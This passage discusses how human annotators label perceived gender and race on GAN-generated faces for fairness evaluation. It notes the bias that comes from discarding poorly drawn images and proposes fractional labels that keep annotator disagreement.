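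A label such as "female" on a generated face can only record how viewers perceive it, because there is no real person to ask. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung warn that annotators who rely on a few facial features will mislabel people who don't fit conventional ideas of men and women, and that annotators' own backgrounds influence their judgements. Their workers agreed almost unanimously on gender, but the images were mostly clear portraits. The researchers also told workers to mark poor-quality images as unidentifiable, then dropped those images, which made up about 3% of the GAN output. If a generator draws one group badly, dropping unidentifiable images removes more of that group and biases the count.

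Race is harder to judge. Maluleke and colleagues found that workers' labels for FairFace often differed from the existing ones. An evaluator can preserve such disagreement by recording every annotator's answer instead of the majority's. If three of four annotators see a face as white and one sees it as Latino, the face can add 0.75 to the white count and 0.25 to the Latino count. Annotators from different countries could then produce different totals for the same pictures, and the difference would show how much a fairness score depends on who labelled them.
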